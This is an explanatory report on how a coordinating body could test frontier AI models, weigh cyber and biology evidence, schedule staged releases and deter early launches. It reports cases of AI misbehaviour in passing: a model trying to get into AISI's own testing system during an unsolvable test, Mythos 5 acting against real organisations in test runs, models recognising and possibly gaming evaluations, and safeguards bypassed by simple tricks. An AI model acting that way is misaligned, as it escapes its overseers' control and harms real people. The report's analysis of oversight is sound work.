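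The body would then run tests that the developer has never seen. A model's training data may include the answers to an old test, so a high score could reflect memory rather than skill. Models also cheat, and a tester who looks only at the score could mistake a successful cheat for skill. In one hacking test, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system. The attempt set off a security alert.

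Next, experts would try to defeat the safeguards on the version meant for the public. Even if they all failed, the public could still succeed by making many more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing every one fail, but 10,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards after those safeguards had survived long expert testing.

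To measure how much the model helps people, the body could randomly assign them to do the same task with or without it. This is the slowest and most expensive step.

Finally, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence that a release is safe enough. Alder might argue that its public model will not cause a wave of break-ins because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, staff close the accounts of people who keep trying, and eighty organisations have already fixed their worst flaws. Reviewers can check each reason and, if the filter turns out to be weak, see how much of the argument still holds.

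Anthropic's August *Risk Report* contains a real example of this kind of argument, about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The argument has eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The claim that severe, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely is supported by four further claims, one of which relies on Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the claim that relies on those tests is weaker, and so is the claim it supports.

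### The claims about Mythos Preview

Outsiders have checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability more thoroughly than most risk claims. Anthropic said that the model found a large number of serious flaws and could turn them into working attacks, and that earlier models were far less capable.

There is good evidence that Claude Mythos Preview finds many security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

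Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Instead, Anthropic published hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents describing some of the flaws. When it later releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. This method is useful for a coordinating body, but outsiders can't tell from a hash how serious a flaw is.

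A larger check gave a less favorable result. Anthropic later said that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. That is still 1,094 serious flaws, but the weaker result shows why a body should not extrapolate from the first couple of hundred cases a developer offers.

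Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) supports Anthropic's claim from outside the company. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws it fixed in one Firefox release as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The model was not solely responsible for the increase, because Mozilla had also built a system that makes an AI model prove each suspected flaw by triggering it. An older public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found many flaws that way.

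The result from curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, was very different. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He never got access to the model, so someone else ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing".

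Stenberg's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. A single scan by one person is a poor measure of what a model can find, whether the result is alarming or reassuring. curl is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do better on other code. The scan also didn't prove that curl was free of vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low, after a community effort to look for more.

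The scan of curl also did not test the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes as Anthropic's main concern. In one of Anthropic's experiments, models tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

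These 181 successes don't mean that the model could take over people's computers. Mozilla explains that Firefox confines each website's code to a restricted area, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to get any further. Mozilla also doesn't normally build attacks to test whether a flaw is usable, so its 180 high ratings are not a count of practical attacks. In its records of the AI's work, one of the browser's existing defences blocked many attempts to escape the restricted area.

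To test whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack, AISI's researchers built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

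Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that finishes three could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could be luck. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement.

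AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A coordinating body should also limit its findings to what its tests can support.

Cloudflare's findings help explain why people disagreed about how far ahead the model was. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes running the model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs, which fits Stenberg's experience. But they usually stopped there, while Mythos Preview combined minor bugs into a serious attack and wrote code to prove it worked. Cloudflare called this "a real step forward", but it gave no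 counts, and it sells protection against the attacks it describes.

Together, these results justify a temporary restriction in April. Several groups confirmed that the model could build attacks other models could not, and Mozilla showed that early access let defenders fix flaws. The results don't show that the model could defeat any network, and its advantage over other models was smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

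Cloudflare also found that the model's own refusals were unreliable. The model declined to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup. The version Cloudflare tested lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on public models, and Cloudflare argued that any public release would need them. The test therefore helped to support the claim that the model was dangerous and to rule out the argument that its own refusals made it safe.

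### When high scores don't help novices

Biology is harder to test than hacking, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work can't do that work by itself. AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help beginners do laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

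Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI hurt performance. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap barely small enough to be due to chance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

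Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. An expert who writes a test question supplies the technical knowledge these participants lacked.

The trial can't rule out a meaningful benefit. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1.

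A coordinating body could copy the trial's methods. Hong and colleagues registered their main question before they started, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the work but had no authority over it. But the results came out six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. A body could not run a trial like this before every release, but it could run one every year or so to check whether its faster tests still predict what people can do.

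### What assessors can miss

Tests stop being informative once a model passes nearly all of them. By April, Anthropic's own hacking tests had mostly become too easy for Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks, which take time to write. METR judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, but based this partly on information from Anthropic. AISI expects the same problem with its tests on undefended networks and plans to add defenders.

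Assessors also have little time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, in the form of 212 test scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the review, but it could edit the text before METR signed it off. METR reviewed Mythos 5.2 under the same terms and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Such reviews provide a useful second opinion on the developer's evidence, but a body would need independent testing for a disputed claim.

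Sometimes an assessor can't run the tests a body needs. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its security and resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A body that relied on AISI alone would have had to delay decisions for about two months or make them without those tests.

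Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass and then cause harm in use. It might also be hard to catch after release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

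A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic audit that looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was aware of being tested. This awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a body can't tell how much to discount a good test result.

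A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less for some evidence about hacking. A model can't fake the discovery of a real flaw in Firefox, though it could hide an ability by trying less hard. Bad behaviour in a test also remains informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated.

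### How often would an alarm be right?

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose a body screens 1,000 models, including modified copies of open-weight ones, and 20 of them are truly dangerous. Its test flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, which makes 67 in total. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore:

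P(dangerous | flagged) = 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

This applies Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how reliable the test for it is. Although the test correctly classifies 95% of harmless models, almost three-quarters of the models it flags are harmless. It also misses two dangerous models.

A second test can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 16 dangerous models and two or three harmless ones will fail both, so a model that fails both has an 87% chance of being dangerous. However, if the body restricted only models that failed both, it would miss about four dangerous models instead of two. The gain is smaller if the two tests share a weakness.

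Testing only frontier models also makes each flag more reliable. If 30% of those models are dangerous, a single flag is right 89% of the time. A flag on an ordinary model should therefore lead to further testing, while a flag on a frontier model might justify an immediate, temporary restriction.

An alarm can also identify a real problem without showing how serious it is. In another AI scan of curl, described on Stenberg's blog, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg called their severity "trivial".

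### When assessors disagree

Anthropic and AISI handled a disagreement well in October, when they published separate investigations of the July incident on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often detected that they were in a test. A body that read only one report would not have known that the question was open.

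The next step would be an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can sometimes suppress its awareness of being tested. If its behaviour then gets much worse, the improvement came largely from awareness, but if it stays good, training is the better explanation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access, and that without it they may soon be unable to check developers' claims about losing control of a model. The body could make such access a condition of accepting a safety case.

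The dispute over Mythos Preview and curl would have required a different experiment. The body could have chosen twenty programs, run Mythos Preview and two public models on each with the same budget, and asked the maintainers to grade the findings without knowing which model produced them. Stenberg and Anthropic would have written down beforehand what result would change their minds, which, as in the biology trial, would have made it harder to explain away an unwelcome answer.

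Common methods would prevent some disputes. If two assessors give a model different amounts of computing, they may get different results without disagreeing about anything. Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's networks was still improving when it reached the spending limit. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop shared practices with developers, which could later inform formal standards. AISI does not intend to make the practices compulsory.

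The body would often have to decide before the experiments were finished. If two assessors disagreed about whether a hosted model was dangerous, the body could let a small early-access group use it while testing continued. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so unresolved evidence of serious danger is a stronger reason to wait than it is for a hosted model.

Experiments can't settle some disagreements. Suppose everyone accepts that a model would let amateurs break into one hospital in fifty, and that it would also help the other forty-nine fix their security flaws a year sooner. The assessors can check those numbers, but they have no special authority to say whether the benefit is worth the harm, so hospitals, developers and governments would have to vote on that.

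## How would a body set a release schedule?

A body that delays a model's release must decide when to end the delay. Waiting protects people only while attackers lack a similar model, and only if defenders use the time to prepare. Once attackers can download an equivalent, further delay only keeps the model from its users.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan around the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals forever. She points out that training the best model costs more each year, while matching any given level of capability gets cheaper. A capability that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years, so a permanent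 ban would have to cover more people and computers every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could control a physical material, enriched uranium.

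Toner would use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build new AI abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for such preparation alongside limits on the models. Toner says the buffer can be lengthened if developers delay the spread of a capability or if forecasters predict it sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. A release schedule delays the spread, and a coordinating body's tests could help forecasters predict new capabilities.

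One reader who disagreed with Toner asked why AI companies should not slow down instead, if they can coordinate at all. Another worried that once a capability had spread, nobody could restrict it again. Toner herself thinks the buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

### Review and restricted access

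Several American plans, including Demis Hassabis's, give testers 30 days to review the model, but defenders can't start using it to patch vulnerabilities until restricted access begins.

The testing and preparation periods should have different lengths, because the first depends on how fast testers work and the second on how fast software makers and infrastructure operators work. A body that treated 30 days as the whole schedule could find that a model was dangerous and have no time left for anyone to prepare.

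Reviewing first also uses up some of the defenders' lead. If rivals are five months behind, a 30-day review takes about a fifth of that lead. A body could let a few major software makers start using the model during the review, but they would need very secure systems because nobody would have fully assessed it yet.

### Date, condition or both

A fixed date is easy to plan around, and Google's Project Zero found that software vendors respond well to one. But the body has to choose the date before it knows how quickly defenders will work or when a rival model will appear. If the date is too early, the public gets the model while hospitals are still testing patches, and if it is too late, everyone is still waiting for the model when attackers already have an equivalent.

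The body could instead make release depend on a condition, such as patching 80% of the serious flaws that the early-access group finds. The choice of condition can greatly change the release date. Anthropic made general release depend on safeguards, and launched Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing. At the last count before the launch, open-source maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. With an 80% patching condition for that software, the public would still not have had the model in November.

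A patching condition can also fail because the number of known flaws keeps growing. If defenders patch 800 of 1,000 known flaws and the model then finds another 1,000, the share patched drops from 80% to 40%, although everyone is safer than before. One slow vendor can hold up the release, and members of the early-access group may not hurry if they enjoy having the model to themselves. They could also meet the target by patching the easiest flaws first.

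A mixed schedule might last at least four weeks, then end when the group has patched 80% of an agreed list, or after 16 weeks at the latest. The agreed list prevents the total from growing, and the final date limits how long a slow vendor can delay the release. Vendors may still treat week 16 as the real deadline and ignore the rest.

The body could also end the stage early if somebody releases an equivalent model. This would spare users a pointless wait, but it would let any developer outside the agreement cut short everyone's preparation by launching such a model. The body would have to test the rival's model for equivalence first, and attackers could use that model during the testing.

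### Who goes first

Software makers and the maintainers of widely used open-source code should usually get access first, because they write the patches that others install. Operators of hospitals, power grids and banks come next, so that they can install those patches and use the model to look for mistakes in their own networks and custom software. Security companies that serve smaller firms could follow, then the smaller firms themselves.

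Anthropic roughly followed this order, adding most of its infrastructure operators only in June. Its next priorities were more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. Aspen Digital's Responsible Advanced Access proposal also recommends phases, and warns that releasing new abilities faster than defenders can absorb them raises costs later.

A body could therefore admit the next group when the current group's backlog starts to shrink, but it should make exceptions for organisations that don't depend on that backlog. For example, a water company whose control system shares no code with a web browser gains nothing by waiting for the browser's maintainers.

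Some defenders could also benefit without getting the whole model. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that in July Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, to governments and trusted partners, who would use it through a security tool. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai offered a code-scanning service based on its GLM-5.3 model while the model itself was available only to trusted partners. A scanning service is harder to misuse if customers must show that they own the code, but this requirement would exclude people who check other people's open-source software.

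### What Glasswing fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, mostly in their own software, but in its update that day Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

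Indirect evidence also suggests that companies fixed many flaws. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a patch, so many of these had probably been fixed. But Epoch AI notes that companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so the model's skill may explain only part of the increase.

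The figures are better for open-source software, where Anthropic searched for flaws itself and reported them to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts. Between those dates, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

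| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the start of September | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 in Anthropic's summary, 202 in its detailed list |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But the number still unpatched tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

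The actual situation is probably somewhat better. Anthropic doesn't know about every patch, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them are false alarms. Many of the rest are not serious. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severe. However, a patch protects only the users who install it.

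Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. His first point fits the open-source figures well but may not fit the partners' own software, where companies can assign staff to patching. In three weeks, Anthropic customers used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, which is over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched by November.

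Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports of flaws more slowly. Another paper from Aspen Digital concludes that the main bottlenecks are now checking reports, finding maintainers with time and installing patches, rather than discovering flaws. A longer delay does little to fix a shortage of maintainers, so a body that wants this software patched would have to pay people to do it.

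### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between early December 2026 and early June 2027. It did not define "Mythos-class" precisely, so whether the prediction comes true depends partly on which models we count.

OpenAI's models were already close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of building attacks from known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5, also from April, was two or three months ahead. By late June, a source had described GPT-5.6 to Axios as "Mythos-like".

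Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, alarmed investors but did not reach this level. The British and American testing institutes reported its test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On AISI's simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to build a full attack for any of 41 known browser flaws, while the best models built them for 20 on average. K3 did complete all 32 network steps in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten small, poorly defended companies.

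The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was more serious. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and gave it to trusted partners first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards by 29 September. They wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. CAISI had found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

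Moonshot followed on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights within 12 days, by 4 November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had done this before.

K3.1 Pro is also close to what Toner feared, a big jump in the abilities of a model that people could already download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company trained K3 further, using much more computing than before. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, the score rose from 33.3% to 81% in 14 weeks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that a version trained with that material scored 90.5%.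 Removing it achieved little, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

Anthropic was therefore right that other companies would catch up, but they did so somewhat sooner than it forecast. Strong rivals appeared before its forecast window opened, and defenders had a lead of five to seven months from 7 April, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro counts as the first equivalent open model. A body that had used the middle of Anthropic's range would have planned for early March 2027, at least four months too late. The date when many companies have such a model matters less for a schedule than the date when the first company releases one without good safeguards.

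AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was a better guide. In July, it estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives a range of early August to early November, which fits both Chinese models. AISI had warned that its estimate might not hold after the big jump in April, so the match may be partly luck. A body could still update such a measurement every month and adjust its schedules.

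### When another month stops paying

Suppose Alder's model, from the earlier example, would let attackers do $1 billion of damage if they got it, or an equivalent, before anyone had patched anything. The early-access group patches 30% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, and damage falls in proportion. Each month of delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits. The body should wait another month if:

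D × F × S > C

Here D is the damage with no patches, F is the share of all flaws the group would patch that month, S is the chance that no rival releases an equivalent model first, and C is the cost of a month's delay.

In the first month the group patches 30% of the flaws. If no rival is coming, S is 1, and waiting that month avoids $300 million of damage and costs $100 million. Waiting a second month avoids $210 million, because the group patches 30% of the remaining 70%. The gain keeps shrinking, and in the fifth month it falls below the monthly cost.

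| Month | Patched by the end | Damage avoided with no rival | With a rival possible and a fixed date | With a rival possible and an early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $300m | $240m | $240m |
| 2 | 51% | $210m | $134m | $168m |
| 3 | 66% | $147m | $75m | $118m |
| 4 | 76% | $103m | $42m | $82m |
| 5 | 83% | $72m | $24m | $58m |

If the body knows that Birch will release an equivalent model at the end of month three, Alder should wait three months instead of four. After that, attackers have Birch's model, so delaying Alder's prevents no further damage.

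The body usually won't know when a rival will release an equivalent system. Suppose there is a 20% chance of it each month. If the body has to fix Alder's date in advance, the third month helps only if no rival appears in any of the three months, which has a 51% chance. Users wait that extra month either way, so the best fixed date is after two months. If the body can end the stage as soon as a rival launches, it decides on the third month only when none has appeared. The chance of getting through that month without a rival is then 80%, and the best plan is to wait up to three months. A flexible schedule can be longer because users wait less if a rival launches early.

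Other assumptions affect the schedule even more. With $10 billion at stake and no rival, the body should wait ten months. Good safeguards on Alder's public version would shorten the wait by making a release less harmful. If the group patched only one percentage point of the flaws each month, close to the pace of Glasswing's open-source work, a month's delay would cost $100 million and avoid only $10 million of damage. The body should then release the model at once or find a way to speed up the patching.

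### Who pays for the delay

The $100 million is an average, and some people would lose much more than others. Most users of a frontier model have no interest in hacking, but they lose its help during a delay, and a release next year would come too late for a patient who needs that help this year. Staging by capability can reduce these losses. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its hacking abilities blocked.

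Defenders outside the early-access group may have weaker tools than they could have had when attackers strike. According to a July Fortune headline that Kahn lists, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to a Chinese model during an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in its way. Safeguards caused that problem rather than a delay, but a company waiting for access has the same choice between weaker tools and a foreign model.

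Smaller software firms can also lose customers. Aspen Digital argues that giving only some companies in an industry early access can affect which supplier customers choose. A bank comparing two suppliers might reasonably prefer the one that has already checked its code with the best model.

A delay is easiest for the largest AI developers. A company with several older models on sale can wait three months for its newest one to earn money. A start-up whose only product is the delayed model still has to pay its staff and computing bills, and may run out of money before the stage ends.

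## What would stop a developer from releasing early?

A developer will keep to a release schedule if breaking it would cost more than it earns. Let G be the extra profit from launching early, F the fine for doing so, p the chance that the developer ends up paying it, and V the value of staying a member of the coordinating body. The developer waits if:

G < p × F + V

In the earlier example, Birch could launch in week six of a ten-week schedule. Suppose each of the four extra weeks would earn it $50 million, and the customers who signed up then and stayed would be worth another $100 million. G, its gain from launching early, is then $300 million. The body can fine Birch $100 million, with an 80% chance of collecting the money. Expulsion would cost Birch another $150 million, mainly because it would lose early access to other members' models. Breaking the schedule therefore costs $230 million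 on average, which is less than G, so Birch launches early. A $200 million fine would raise the average cost to $310 million, which is slightly more than G, so Birch would wait.

The body would almost certainly notice a public launch, so p depends mostly on whether it is willing to impose the fine and whether the courts uphold the fine.

Longer schedules need larger penalties. If Birch had been ready in week two, it would have gained eight weeks and $500 million by launching then, so the $200 million fine would not have stopped it. Fines also do little to deter a start-up that will run out of money before the schedule ends, because it can't pay them.

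### When each developer watches the others

Birch also has to guess what Alder will do. The table gives invented profits for Birch, in millions of dollars, with the $200 million fine in the last column.

| What happens | Birch's profit without penalties | Birch's profit with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 500 | 500 |
| Birch launches early, Alder waits | 800 | 490 |
| Birch waits, Alder launches early | 200 | 200 |
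| Both launch early | 350 | 350 |

The last row is the same in both columns because a body that everyone ignores can't collect fines.

Without penalties, Birch earns more by launching early whatever Alder does. If Alder faces the same figures, both launch early and earn $350 million each, although each would have earned $500 million if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With penalties, Birch prefers to wait if Alder waits and to launch if Alder launches, which makes the situation an assurance game. Reassuring Birch that Alder will wait can then lead Birch to wait too, which it could not do without penalties.

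Birch needs to be nearly certain that Alder will wait, though. If q is the chance that Alder waits, Birch expects to earn, in millions of dollars, 500q + 200(1 − q) by waiting and 490q + 350(1 − q) by launching. Waiting is better only if q is above about 94%. A fine of $375 million would reduce Birch's profit from launching alone to $350 million, and Birch would then wait if it thought Alder was more likely than not to wait. A body should therefore set penalties well above the minimum, so that members keep waiting even when they doubt each other.

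*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this example. High trust means a high q. Shared upside means developers do well if they all wait (the 500), and shared downside means they do badly if they all rush (the 350). Low advantage means launching alone brings little extra profit (the 490). Low exposure means a developer loses little if it waits and its rival doesn't (the 200).

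A body can influence most of these. For example, if the schedule ends as soon as a rival launches, Birch can respond immediately and will lose less if Alder launches early. If this raised the 200 to 300, Birch would need to be only 83% sure that Alder will wait.

### Access, reputation and sales

The other members can immediately punish a developer that releases early by no longer sharing models and information with it. Linux kernel developers rely on the same threat to protect their embargoes and consider it effective, and OpenBSD lost early notice of future flaws after KRACK. But the threat is weakest against the developer with the best model, because that developer has little use for the others' models. Cutting off information could also hurt the public. If members stopped telling Birch about new jailbreaks, criminals could keep using them on Birch's model. The body should therefore cut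 off early access to models but keep sending safety warnings.

Bad publicity is just as fast, but has a poor record as a deterrent. Kachwala (2025), in *AI firms' safety practices 'fail to meet global norms'*, reported on the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, whose expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta fell far short of emerging global standards. The companies already knew from earlier editions that outsiders were grading them. A developer that launches first also gets a lot of good publicity.

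Reputation may have more effect on recruitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, though he has a motive to believe this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. Even if Amodei is right, a developer usually gives up less by copying a rival's safety practice than by postponing its main product.

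Governments could refuse to buy from developers that release early. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Even if all that money had gone to Birch, losing it would not have outweighed a $300 million gain. The framework also objects that AI doesn't have to pass the safety reviews and independent tests that a new weapon does, so the Pentagon would have to write rules before it could enforce them. No government is known to have used its purchasing to hold a developer to a release date.

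Blocking sales has worked, at least against an American company. In June, the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their launch. The threat alone may also be enough. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the leading developers were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". For a company that earns most of its money from American customers, being shut out of the US market could cost far more than any fine in the Birch example. However, this power belongs to the government, which would have to agree to use it on a coordinating body's behalf.

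### Courts, insurers and stock exchanges

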